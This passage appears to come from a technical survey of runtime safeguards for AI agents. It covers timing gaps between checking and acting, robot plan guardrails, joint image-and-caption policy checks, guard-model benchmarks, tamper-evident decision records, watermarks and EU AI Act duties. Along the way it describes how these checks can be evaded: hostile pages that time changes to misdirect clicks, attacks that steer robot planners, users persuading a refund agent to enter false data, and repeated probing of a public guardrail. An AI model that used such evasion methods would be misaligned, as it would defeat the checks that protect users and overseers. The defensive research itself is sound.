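Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 web tasks five times with each of three models. Secure-CUA completed 53.55 percent of them on average, compared with 55.12 percent for an ordinary agent and 13.17 percent for CaMeL-CUA. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Secure-CUA completed 20.4 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent on one site, but with Claude Opus 5 it completed up to 13.4 points fewer. Secure-CUA took about 426 seconds per task, three times as long as the ordinary agent.

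These runs contained no attacks. The case for Secure-CUA's security relies on a proof that assumes the software covers everything an attacker controls. People wrote the covering rules by hand for each site, and if they missed a new advertising slot, its contents would reach the models. Choudhary and colleagues don't report how often the target check rejected a correct click.

### When the screen changes before the click

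The *check-to-use gap* is the time between checking an action and carrying it out, during which the facts the decision relied on can change. For an agent that works from screenshots, the gap opens when the software captures the screen, so it includes the seconds the model spends choosing an action. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news site where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the area the agent intends to click. A person would notice the advertisement and wait or close it.

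They tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. The cases cover three kinds of change:

- A control moves or something covers it, as when a carousel rotates to the next advertisement.
- A value changes, as when a ticket rises from $500 to $700 after an agent with a $600 limit has decided to buy.
- A step expires, as when a one-time password runs out before the agent submits it.

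Three of the ten agents handled controls that moved, because they refer to an element of the page instead of a point on the screen. If the element disappears, the action usually fails harmlessly. But all ten agents acted on outdated values and missed deadlines. An agent that identifies the "Buy" button by name can still click it after the price has changed.

Jiang and colleagues' defence records changes to the page while the model is choosing an action. It uses two built-in browser features. One detects changes to the page's structure, attributes and text, and the other detects changes in the size of its elements. Just before the click, the system checks the record. If there were no changes, the click goes ahead. Otherwise, the system cancels the click and alerts the user.

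The defence was added to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and each case was run ten times. Without the defence, all 14 cases went wrong at least once, and an instruction in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no difference. With the defence, no case went wrong in any run, and each action took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

The test did not measure false blocks, and there could be many. The system ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but a refreshed advertisement anywhere on the page can stop a click. If a busy page changes at random, on average once every 30 seconds, and the model takes 10 seconds to choose a click, the chance of at least one change in that time is 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28 percent. The system would then cancel more than a quarter of the clicks, most of them unnecessarily.

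HCU checks less before acting. If the agent names a control, HCU finds that control again immediately before the action and confirms that it is the same one. If the control is gone or has been replaced, HCU refuses the action rather than substituting a control with a similar name. If the agent gives coordinates, HCU compares the current window layout, including which window is active and which ones overlap, with the layout in the last screenshot. If the layout has changed, HCU returns a new screenshot instead of clicking.

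An advertisement refreshing in a corner of the page would not trigger either check. But the window comparison would probably miss a button that moved within a page, because the browser window stays in place. Neither check covers a price that the agent read earlier.

In HCU's main tests with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 calls to the desktop tools, or 0.8 percent, ended in an error about outdated state. Wang and colleagues don't separate correct refusals from false blocks, and they didn't test the agent with these checks switched off. In one recorded case, HCU refused a batch of clicks in a word processor and returned a fresh screenshot, and the agent then sent seven actions with corrected coordinates. A false block handled this way adds one step, whereas Jiang and colleagues' system stops and alerts the user.

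| System | What it checks before input | Measured cost | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Whether the page has changed since the agent read it | Under 0.05 seconds per action | Not measured |
| HCU | Whether the control or the window layout is the same | Not measured separately | At most 0.8% of calls |
| Secure-CUA | Whether the agent may use the control and the control suits the action | About 3 times the run time, for the whole system | Not measured |

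Secure-CUA checks for something different from the other two. It can confirm that a field is editable, but the field's contents may have changed since the agent planned the action.

### Why a last-moment check does not close the gap

Jiang and colleagues' system runs the final check of the record and the click as two separate commands, about 0.13 seconds apart. The page's scripts keep running in between, and the browser may also report a change late. On the busy page in the earlier example, a random change has about a 0.4 percent chance of happening in 0.13 seconds, compared with 28 percent over the full 10 seconds.

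A hostile page doesn't change at random, but it has to guess when the gap will occur. If the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, a single change has at best this chance of landing in the gap:

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

With a thinking time of 10 to 15 seconds, the formula predicts that at most 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 percent, of changes will get through. Jiang and colleagues ran two sets of 1,000 trials with deliberately timed changes, and 2 got through in one set and 3 in the other. This is about a tenth of the predicted maximum, presumably because real timings are less regular. Even at 0.2 percent, a page visited by 10,000 agents could misdirect about 20 clicks.

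The gap closes only if the check and the action form one indivisible step, so that nothing can happen between them. Programmers call such a step *atomic*. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept a click together with its conditions, for example:

```json
{
  "action": "click",
  "x": 812,
  "y": 440,
  "only_if": {
    "role": "button",
    "name": "Save draft"
  }
}
```

The browser would test the conditions and click in a single step, or reject the click and prompt the agent to look again. It could instead freeze a small part of the page briefly. Browsers currently give outside agents no general way to do either.

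Conditions would also reduce false blocks, because they cover only the facts the decision relied on. A changed advertisement would not block the click unless it covered the button. But a browser can guarantee only what is on the page. If the airline raises the fare on its server and the page still shows the old one, the condition holds and the agent pays too much. To prevent this, the airline's server would have to accept an order such as "buy only at $600 or less" and compare the price as it makes the sale.

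The same problem affects agents that never look at a screen. An agent might read an invoice, decide that it is correct, and pay it after somebody has replaced the file. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench ("time of check to time of use") to measure this in *Mind the Gap*. The benchmark has 66 tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work, and in 56 of them the agent could rely on something that had changed since it looked.

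Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looks for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14 percent of those the agent actually planned.
- Combining two tools into one, so that the model doesn't have to think between them, shortened the gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

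With all the defences in place, the share of runs with the flaw fell from 12 to 8 percent. On 66 tasks that is a drop from roughly 8 runs to 5, which could be chance. The defences also shortened the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Another program could still change the file during those 0.08 seconds unless the file system locked it, although Lilienthal and Hong call the combined tools atomic.

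Some clicks will still go wrong, and an agent also has to check what happened before it tries again, because clicking "Send" twice may send two emails. HCU therefore reports either that it sent no input or that the input may have gone through with an unknown result. The agent can safely repeat the click only if HCU sent no input.

### Robot commands

The effect of a robot's command also depends on its surroundings. `move_to(x=2.0, y=3.5)` may send a delivery robot to an empty patch of floor or to a spot where it blocks a fire exit. A checker that receives only the coordinates can confirm that they lie inside the building, but it needs a map of the scene to tell whether the robot would block the exit. Choudhary and colleagues note that an attacker could also place misleading content in the physical environment, where a robot's camera would pick it up.

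Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot carries it out. It works in two stages. First, a separate language model that the designers treat as trusted combines general safety rules with information about the robot's surroundings, and turns them into precise requirements for that place. If a rule says never to block an exit and the map shows an exit at door 3, the requirement might be

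□ ¬ parked_at(door_3)

where □ means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". This notation is *temporal logic*, which can also express order, such as "do not enter the laboratory until someone has unlocked it".

In the second stage, an ordinary program compares the plan with these requirements. If the plan conflicts with any of them, the program searches for one that meets them all and stays as close as possible to the user's request. For example, the robot might still deliver its parcel but wait beside door 3 instead of in front of it.

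Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a real robot, using attacks that manipulated the planning model into proposing harmful actions. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 percent to below 2.5 percent, and the researchers report no loss of performance on safe plans.

The logical check guarantees only that the plan meets the requirements as written. If the trusted model leaves out a requirement, or the map doesn't show the exit, an unsafe plan can pass.

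The delay between checking an action and completing it is also much longer for a robot than for a click. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 42 metres while a robot carries out a 30-second plan, so a path that was clear at the start may be blocked by the end. The robot should check again before each movement, and it needs sensors that can stop it partway through one.

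## Actions that carry images or recordings

A tool call that publishes a photo usually contains only the photo's file name, so a checker that reads the call can't tell what the public will see. Suppose Maria is away when her replacement lamp is due, and she has sent the shop a picture of her front door to help the courier find the house. The shop's agent, which also runs its social media account, proposes this post:

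```json
{
  "tool": "create_post",
  "arguments": {
    "account": "lampshop",
    "audience": "public",
    "caption": "Maria is away until the 20th, but her new lamp will be waiting!",
    "image": "uploads/IMG_0412.jpg"
  }
}
```

The photo shows the house number and a street sign. The shop's policy forbids public posts that reveal where a customer lives. This post reveals that and also gives the dates when the house will be empty.

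### How separate checks approve the post

| Checker | What it receives | Why it approves |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Tool, account, audience, file name | The agent may post publicly to this account, and the file is in an allowed folder |
| Image classifier | The picture | A front door is not violent or sexual |
| Text filter | The caption | A first name and a date are normal in a friendly message |

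Each checker's decision is correct for the part it received, but the right decision about the whole action depends on the photo, the caption and the recipient together. Making one checker stricter would not help much. If the image classifier blocked every picture of a house, the agent couldn't send the photo to the courier, who needs both the picture and the dates.

### A combined check

1. The enforcement point fetches the file itself. The name `IMG_0412.jpg` could refer to a different picture a minute later, and a web address could return one picture to the checker and another to the social network. If the fetch fails, the enforcement point refuses the post.
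2. It copies the file to storage that the agent can't change and computes a cryptographic hash of the copy. This hash replaces the file name in the call's canonical form, so the approval covers the picture as well as the caption, account and audience.
3. Guard models check the photo alone, the caption alone, and the two together. The separate checks might find a house number and a customer's name. The joint check has to determine whether the pair reveals where that customer lives.
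4. The policy engine receives these results along with the account, the audience and the purpose for which the shop obtained the photo.
5. If the engine approves, the upload program confirms the hash and sends the stored copy to the approved account with the approved audience setting. It never opens the original file name again.

The photo's purpose, like the price in a refund request, should come from the shop's own records. If the shop had marked the photo "for delivery" when it arrived, one written rule could have stopped the post without any image model. But only a check of the picture itself could catch a customer's address label in the background of a photo that an employee took for publicity.

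Recordings go through the same steps. The agent might attach `call_317.mp3` to a polite email to the lamp's manufacturer, and Maria might read out her card number in the recording. The shop could allow the same file to go to its own payments team.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which gives a policy engine structured information about an action and the results of other checkers. The program that runs the agent, called the *host*, consults ACS at up to eight points, such as when a user's message arrives, just before a tool runs, and just before the agent sends a reply.

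For Maria's post, the host would call ACS before the tool runs and pass it a *snapshot* of whatever the policy might need, such as who gave the instruction and what the agent did earlier. ACS then runs the checkers that the developer has listed in a configuration file and combines everything into one input for the engine. In this example the five outer field names are Microsoft's, while the checker names and most of the details inside are made up:

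```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "path": "$.tool_call.args",
    "value": {
      "account": "lampshop",
      "audience": "public",
      "caption": "Maria is away until the 20th, but her new lamp will be waiting!",
      "image_hash": "9f2c..."
    }
  },
  "snapshot": { "image_collected_for": "delivery" },
  "annotations": {
    "image_guard": { "house_number": true },
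    "caption_guard": { "names_customer": true },
    "joint_guard": { "reveals_customer_home": 0.91 }
  },
  "tool": { "name": "create_post", "clearance": ["public"] }
}
```

A Rego rule could allow a public post only if the shop collected the image for publicity and the joint score is below 0.5. If either fact were missing, the post would stay blocked.

According to the documentation for Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS), a checker can be a classifier, a language model or an outside service. The engine can allow, warn, deny, escalate or transform. "Transform" returns a changed version, which here might be the caption without Maria's name. If ACS hits an error, it denies the action.

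ACS keeps no memory between calls, so the host has to include any relevant history in each one. Its decisions are repeatable only if the checkers return the same results each time, which guard models might not do.

Microsoft's announcement and documentation overview cover only part of the combined check:

| Step | What ACS provides | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the file | Nothing described | Code that opens the reference |
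| Fix and hash the bytes | Nothing described | Protected storage and a hash |
| Classify the media and text | A way to run checkers and pass on their results | The models, access to the file, and a joint check |
| Add recipient and purpose | Places for both in the input | Correct values from trusted records |
| Decide | A call to the policy engine and a standard decision | The rules |
| Release | The decision | Code that obeys it and sends only the approved bytes |

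The project also has a longer formal specification, which developers should check before assuming that ACS has no file handling. ACS is in public preview, so its details may change.

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* reports tests of ACS on a demonstration banking agent. One rule required verified authorization before the agent used records of customers in sensitive risk tiers. The agent broke it in 8 percent of the relevant cases with no new control, 6 percent with a stricter prompt, and none with a Rego rule in ACS. A second test covered people who claimed authority they hadn't proved. No field in the request could identify them, so Microsoft added a classifier. The classifier and a stricter prompt each eliminated the violations, but the agent mishandled 27 percent of legitimate requests with the classifier, no more than before it was added, and 47 percent with the prompt.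 Microsoft ran these tests itself, using artificial conversations, and they don't show how well ACS works with photos or recordings.

### Guard models for several media

The joint check needs a model that can process the photo and the caption together. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that accepts text, images, video and audio. One of the paper's examples of a combined harm is the message "I want to fly" with a photo of someone standing on a rooftop. The guard returns a verdict, the type of violation and a written explanation.

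The two versions, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, are both built on Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model for the same media. Zhu and colleagues trained them on about 210,000 labelled samples with explanations written by larger models. Training the larger version with the explanations raised its accuracy on all three tests that combine text with another medium, while training it without them lowered its accuracy on two of the three.

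In the team's own tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of OmniGuard also scored higher than two specialist models. Its average F1 score was 77.2 on text, against 66.0 for Llama Guard 3, and 74.9 on images, against 70.9 for LlavaGuard.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same Qwen models. The guard is first trained to write out its reasoning before giving separate verdicts on the user's request and the AI's reply. A second training stage rewards correct verdicts and penalizes long reasoning only when both verdicts are right, so the guard can still reason at length about hard cases. This shortened the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 and slightly improved the F1 scores.

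The table compares the 7-billion version with guards that cover fewer media.

| Test | GuardReasoner-Omni, F1 | More specialized guard, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, average of nine tests | 82.0 | 84.3 (Qwen3Guard 4B) |
| Images, UnsafeBench | 81.7 | 76.0 (GuardReasoner-VL 7B) |
| Images, VLGuard | 75.2 | 77.9 (GuardReasoner-VL 7B) |
| Images with text, HoliSafe | 92.6 | 74.4 (GuardReasoner-VL 7B) |
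| Video, XD-Violence | 95.9 | 95.9 (HolmesVAU 2B) |

GuardReasoner-Omni performs about as well as the specialists on single media and much better on images with text. Its HoliSafe result is better evidence of that lead than its overall image score of 92.4. Nearly half the weight in that average comes from its score of 99.6 on SPA-VL, a dataset that also supplied training examples. On video, it compares less favourably than the table suggests, because SafeWatch, a video guard, was more accurate on two of three tests. On audio, the paper's only comparison is with a general model, and GuardReasoner-Omni's F1 was a low 45.4 on MuTox, a multilingual test of toxic speech.

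### Results on combined harms

Both guards did much worse in an independent test. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran them on SIUO, a set of cases in which the text and the image are each safe but the combination is not. A text classifier and an image classifier that each judged their own part correctly would catch none of these cases. The next table also shows how often the guards flagged harmless images, both with ordinary questions and with wording copied from known attacks.

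| Guard | Combined harms caught | Ordinary harmless pairs flagged | Harmless pairs with attack-like wording flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |

OmniGuard missed nearly all harms of the kind its own rooftop example describes. GuardReasoner-Omni caught most of them, but with far too many false alarms for routine use. If a shop made 1,000 posts and 10 contained a combined harm, GuardReasoner-Omni would correctly flag about 7 of those and wrongly flag about 208 others, based on its rates in the first two columns. The last column matters less to a shop, because few captions resemble "List steps in detail to perform this activity."

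Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model that Google has since replaced, caught about as many combined harms as GuardReasoner-Omni and raised a tenth as many false alarms on ordinary pairs. A general model with a good prompt is therefore worth trying before a developer chooses a specialized guard. All these tests used questions sent to an AI, so the rates could differ for outgoing posts.

Video without text was even harder to check. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 8 percent of the unsafe clips in one set, and OmniGuard-7B caught 26 percent. When the clips came with text, the rates rose to 73 and 53 percent, respectively.

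Part of the problem may be that a guard can learn which labels go with which examples without learning why a combination is harmful. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) found that training detectors on labels helped considerably on familiar data but transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. The paper's alternative is to reward a model for finding and connecting the evidence in each medium, as well as for a correct verdict.

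Pictures that are harmless individually can also be harmful when posted together. For example, one photo might show Maria's door and another the street sign. MiShield, the guard in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), judges such sets of individually harmless images, and was right 91.1 percent of the time on the paper's own test. Its errors included connecting innocent details into a threatening story and finding an innocent explanation for a harmful set.

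### No test with a destination

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found no benchmark that tests attached media together with the arguments of an action. One search covered papers since June 2025 on tool-call guards that handle attachments, and the other covered papers since December 2025 on guards for several types of media. Such a benchmark may exist outside arXiv or be described in terms the searches did not use.

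The closest studies only partly cover checking an action together with the image it would send. The guards in *GuardianAgentBench* receive the agent's plan, the proposed call and its arguments. For Maria's post, those would include the file name but not necessarily the picture. The guard in *OSGuard* can receive a screenshot with the proposed actions, but the screenshot shows where the agent is working and isn't something it is about to send.

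A useful benchmark would include matched cases, such as Maria's photo and caption sent once to the courier and once to the public account. Scoring each pair together, as the Policy Shift Score does, would give no credit to a guard that ignored the recipient.

### Conflicting verdicts and different scales

In Maria's case, two checkers find nothing wrong, but the joint check finds a violation. A majority vote would release the post, even though the two approvals don't cover the combination, so the joint check should be able to block a post on its own.

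Conflicts are harder to resolve when the image is flagged but the text suggests it is acceptable. For example, an image classifier may flag a wound that the caption identifies as part of a first-aid lesson. Whether the caption can override the flag should depend on the category. A policy might allow this for medical images but never for sexual images of children. Blocking whenever any checker flags something is simpler, but each added checker adds false blocks.

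Scores from different checkers can also mean different things. *Multimodal Public Preview Blog* (Shao, 2024) describes a Microsoft service that checks images and text together and rates severity as 0, 2, 4 or 6. Other classifiers return a number between 0 and 1, and OmniGuard's main result is "safe" or "unsafe". Dividing a severity of 4 by 6 does not give a probability of 0.67, because a checker can have high confidence in a mild violation or low confidence in a serious one.

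The developer can find out what each checker's ratings mean by running it on a few hundred of the organization's own labelled posts. If 30 of the 200 posts that a checker rated 4 broke the policy, a rating of 4 from that checker means about a 15 percent chance of a violation for similar posts. The policy engine can then use a separate cut-off for each checker, as AudioGuard's rules do for voice and words. The developer has to repeat the test whenever a checker changes.

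### Files that change after approval

Social networks often resize and recompress pictures, so the published file's hash will not match the approved one. The shop can use the hash to prove which file it sent, but not what people see. The difference is usually harmless, but an automatic crop could remove the words "staged photo" from the edge of a picture. A transparent image can look different even without an edit, since black writing is readable on a white background but invisible on a black one.

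The safest order is to do every conversion the shop controls, including removing hidden data, and then hash and check the result. Phone photos often contain the coordinates of where they were taken, which a classifier that receives only the pixels can't detect. A picture of the lamp on a plain table could reveal Maria's address to anyone who downloaded the file.

If the social network offers a private draft, the shop can upload the approved file there, download the converted version and check it before making it public. A perceptual hash can detect a large change, but might miss a small one such as a lost label. Any edit the check makes also produces a new file, so if a "transform" decision blurs the house number, the blurred picture needs its own hash and another check that the number is unreadable.

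### Private media and outside checkers

The joint check can disclose the information the policy protects. Sending the photo and caption to an outside service shows another company Maria's name, her house and the dates she will be away. ACS allows an outside service as a checker, so the developer has to decide which files that service may receive, as with any other recipient.

Running the written rules first reduces this exposure. The rule about photos collected for delivery would deny the post before any picture left the shop. For the remaining files, the shop could run a guard on its own computers. The released OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni models are small enough for this, but the shop would have to accept OmniGuard's missed violations or GuardReasoner-Omni's false alarms. Sending the outside service a written description instead of the photo would protect Maria better, but if the description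 is only "a front door", the service can't know that the house number is readable.

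## Records, labels and legal duties

Months after the shop's agent pays a $180 refund, an auditor may ask why the checker allowed it. The payment company's log records only that the money went out. Fatmi points out that such a log looks the same whether a policy permitted the action, no policy covered it, a person approved it, or the enforcement point failed. The auditor needs a *decision record*, a stored account of what the checker examined, which policy version it used and what it decided.

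### What a decision record contains

Faramesh, Fatmi's authorization system, writes a record for every decision, including refusals. The record for the short email that Faramesh reduced to canonical form earlier has six fields:

| Field | Content for this email |
|---|---|
| Action | Hash of the canonical form |
| Policy | Version 12 |
| *State* (the facts the engine relied on, such as how much the agent has already spent) | Hash of those facts |
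| Verdict | `DEFER`, meaning that the engine escalated the email to a person |
| Time | 18 January 2025, 03:00 UTC |
| Link | Hash of the previous record |

Storing hashes keeps the email's text out of the log, but nobody can recover an email from its hash. The shop therefore also has to keep the original action, policy and state so that an auditor can look them up to replay a decision. The hashes let the auditor confirm that they are the right ones. Fatmi includes this lookup in a definition, but writes next to it that replay needs nothing beyond the record. With 64 KB of state per decision, the size in Fatmi's main test, 1,000 decisions a day would take up about 23 GB a year.

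Records from other checkers need extra fields. A guard model may give a different score on a second run, so the record should include the score, the cut-off and the model version. If a person made the decision, the record should identify them and include what the approval card showed. For a picture, the record needs the hash of the exact file the service released.

### The linked ledger

If someone changes the verdict in record 17 from `DEFER` to `PERMIT`, that record's hash will no longer match the one stored in record 18, so an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

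Someone who controls the whole log could get around this by recomputing record 18 and every record after it. They could also delete the newest records, since no later record refers to them. Fatmi claims only that the ledger makes tampering evident, not that it prevents it, and assumes that the software writing the ledger is trustworthy. The shop can rely less on that assumption by sending the newest hash to an outside auditor every hour. A rewritten chain would then fail to match the auditor's copy, unless the rewrite affected only records added since the last hash was sent.

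The ledger records decisions but not executions, so it can show that the engine refused a refund but not that the payment program withheld it. To check that, the auditor has to compare the ledger with the payment company's log. Any payment in the log without a matching approval in the ledger got past the check.

### Replaying a decision

A policy engine returns the same decision for the same inputs, so an auditor can rerun an old decision without sending anything. In Fatmi's example, the email gets `DEFER` again under the same policy and state, but `DENY` if the policy is stricter or the state changes.

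If the replay under the original conditions gives a different answer, either the stored inputs are wrong or the engine has changed. Replay under new conditions helps with planning. A shop that wants to lower its refund limit can run last month's refunds through the new policy and count the refusals the same afternoon. By contrast, the log-only trial that Kaptein and colleagues recommend takes as long as the period the shop wants to observe.

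Replaying a decision is less conclusive when it depended on a guard model's score. The auditor can rerun the rules on the stored score and confirm that they produce the recorded verdict. But checking whether the model would give that score again requires the same version of the model, which its provider may have retired.

### Proving that the check ran

The shop writes its own ledger, so a customer using its agent has to trust the shop's claim that a check ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a check ran while keeping the agent's instructions private. The method relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-protected area that can sign a statement about which program is running inside it.

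1. The developer loads a public program containing the guardrail into the protected area, and the hardware computes the program's hash, *m*.
2. The developer adds the private agent. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the public program.
3. For each reply, the program computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the user's message and *r* is the reply.
4. The hardware signs *m* and *d* with a key that the developer can't use.
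5. The user computes *m* from the published code and *d* from the conversation, then checks both against the signed statement.

If the developer altered the guardrail, *m* would not match, and if the developer edited the reply, *d* would not match. Jin and colleagues simulated 10 changes to the guardrail, 100 to the signed statement and 100 to the reply, and verification detected every change. The user still has to trust the hardware operator, which was Amazon in these tests.

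The protection made replies about 34 percent slower on average. With a content-safety check, a reply took roughly 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), while an ordinary one that could run the same agent cost $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month).

In the test, the program called the guard model, Llama Guard 3, through an outside service. The signature shows that the program made the call, but the user has to trust the service to have run the right model. Llama Guard 3 also missed 46 percent of the unsafe examples, and a proof attached to one of those would still be valid. Because the guardrail must be public, a dishonest developer can keep testing harmful content against it until something passes. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

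### Accurate records of wrong decisions

If a customer persuades the agent to enter `damaged_item` for an undamaged lamp, the shop will refund it. The ledger will still be intact, a replay will give the same approval, and a hardware proof would show that the engine ran.

The shop can estimate how often this happens by having a person investigate a random sample of cases from the ledger. If 4 of 200 approved refunds are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent. The reviewer needs evidence that the engine didn't have, such as a photo of the lamp, because rereading the same fields would only repeat the mistake.

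### Signed origin data

People who see a published picture don't have access to the ledger, so a service can attach information to the picture itself. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A service that follows it adds a *manifest*, a list of statements such as "an AI model generated this image" or "an editor cropped it". The service signs the manifest, which includes a hash of the picture.

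Viewing software checks the signature, recomputes the hash and shows who signed. If someone has retouched the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hash won't match.

The manifest is easy to lose because it is usually stored in the file's metadata. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many websites discard metadata when they recompress a picture. Removing location data from a photo may delete the manifest too. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence about where a picture came from. Some services keep a copy of the manifest online and use a watermark or a perceptual hash to find it.

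A valid signature shows who made the statements but does not prove that they are true. Someone could display an AI-generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its photos. The camera's signature would be genuine, but a viewer might think the scene was real.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In a simple version, the generator has a secret pattern *w* with a random +1 or −1 for each pixel. It adds a small multiple *a* of the pattern to the brightness *x* of each pixel:

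*y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *a* · *w*ᵢ

To look for the watermark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness and computes

score = (1/*n*) · (*y*₁*w*₁ + *y*₂*w*₂ + … + *y*ₙ*w*ₙ)

where *n* is the number of pixels. The picture's own contribution nearly cancels out because the pattern is random, which leaves a score close to *a*. Without a watermark, the score is close to 0. If pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of σ, the score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√*n*.

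For example, suppose *a* is 1 brightness level, σ is 50, and the picture has a million pixels. The chance variation is 0.05, so the watermark stands out by 20 standard deviations. Cropping the picture to 10,000 pixels raises the chance variation to 0.5, and the watermark then stands out by only 2. A detector with a threshold of 2 standard deviations would also flag about 2 percent of unmarked pictures. Production watermarks typically use trained neural networks and survive more kinds of editing, but a small crop still contains less evidence than the full picture.

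Heavy compression can also remove a watermark, and so can running the picture through another image generator that redraws it slightly. Someone who learns the watermark's pattern can add it to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated. Ordinary viewers can't check for a watermark unless its owner gives them a detector.

### A label is no evidence that the content met a policy

A manifest or watermark can show that a machine made an image, but not whether the image is harmful. A harmless birthday card may lack both, while a sexual image of a real woman made without her consent can carry a valid manifest and a strong watermark.

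A service could add a signed entry to the manifest, stating that the picture passed policy version 12 and giving the hash of the decision record. The entry would help an investigator find the record. But the pass would still be the service's own claim, and another site's policy might forbid the same picture.

Labels also affect the order of processing steps. A watermark changes the pixels, so the service should add it before the final check and hash. The service should also remove location data before attaching the manifest.

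### Marking duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act assigns most labelling duties to *providers*, who put AI systems on the market, and some to *deployers*, who use them professionally. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed several of the Act's dates.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Mark synthetic output, new systems | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic output, systems on the market before that date | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
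| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| No intimate imagery without consent, no child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
| Keep automatic logs | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers audio, images, video and text. The mark must be machine-readable and disclose that the content is artificial or manipulated, according to law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The European Parliament's news release *AI Act* calls these "watermarking obligations", but Article 50(2) does not prescribe a single technique, so signed metadata may also have a role. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of answers from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the extra four months for older systems do not extend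 to other transparency duties, such as the one on deepfakes.

The log requirement covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it will not apply to most of the agents described so far. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, and the shop would keep decision records for its own protection.

### The EU's bans on sexual imagery

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act adds two bans, one on child sexual abuse material and one on realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent.

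A provider breaks a ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material. A provider of a general image generator also breaks it if both of these conditions hold:

- The system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent such output reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

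A deployer breaks a ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental image does not count.

The second condition gives checks before release a legal role. In the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union lists safeguards that could help, including cleaned training data, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output controls and content classifiers. It doesn't require any particular one. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. This is softer than the article's "reliably prevent". Neither phrase sets a maximum miss rate, so a provider can't tell from the text whether a rate like the 0.52 percent that OpenAI measured on hostile sexual prompts is low enough. But because safeguards must work "demonstrably", providers have good reason to keep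 test results and decision records.

A nudity classifier can't apply the ban on intimate imagery exactly, because the ban doesn't cover cartoonish bodies, nude images that show no identifiable person, or edits such as brightening an existing photo without exposing more of the person. The image also doesn't show whether the person consented. Providers of systems meant for intimate imagery are expected to distribute them in a way that lets users collect and demonstrate consent. Most general services will presumably find it easier to block all realistic nudity of real people and accept that some permitted images will be blocked.

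Testing a safeguard against abuse material raises a legal problem, because a test that gets past the safeguard produces an illegal image. The regulation allows for such testing where national law provides a defence for it, so a provider should get legal advice before testing.

### The Grok investigations

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain the bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one in March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content. The wave of sexualized Grok images came between the Commission's proposal and the Council's addition.

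*Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that four regulators opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexualized images: the European Commission, the Irish Data Protection Commission, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, and the UK communications regulator Ofcom. Opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law or which safeguards would have been enough.

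The EU's new bans don't apply to events in January 2026, but those events show how the test for providers might work. Users made the images without any technical modification, by asking a chatbot built into a social network, and the number of images suggests that the result was easy to reproduce. The remaining issue would be whether the safeguards were reasonable. X restricted the feature twice within a week, which suggests that the first restriction was not enough. Deleting posts afterwards would count toward correcting misuse, but a provider would also have to show that it took reasonable measures to prevent the images.

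### Removal and labelling duties elsewhere

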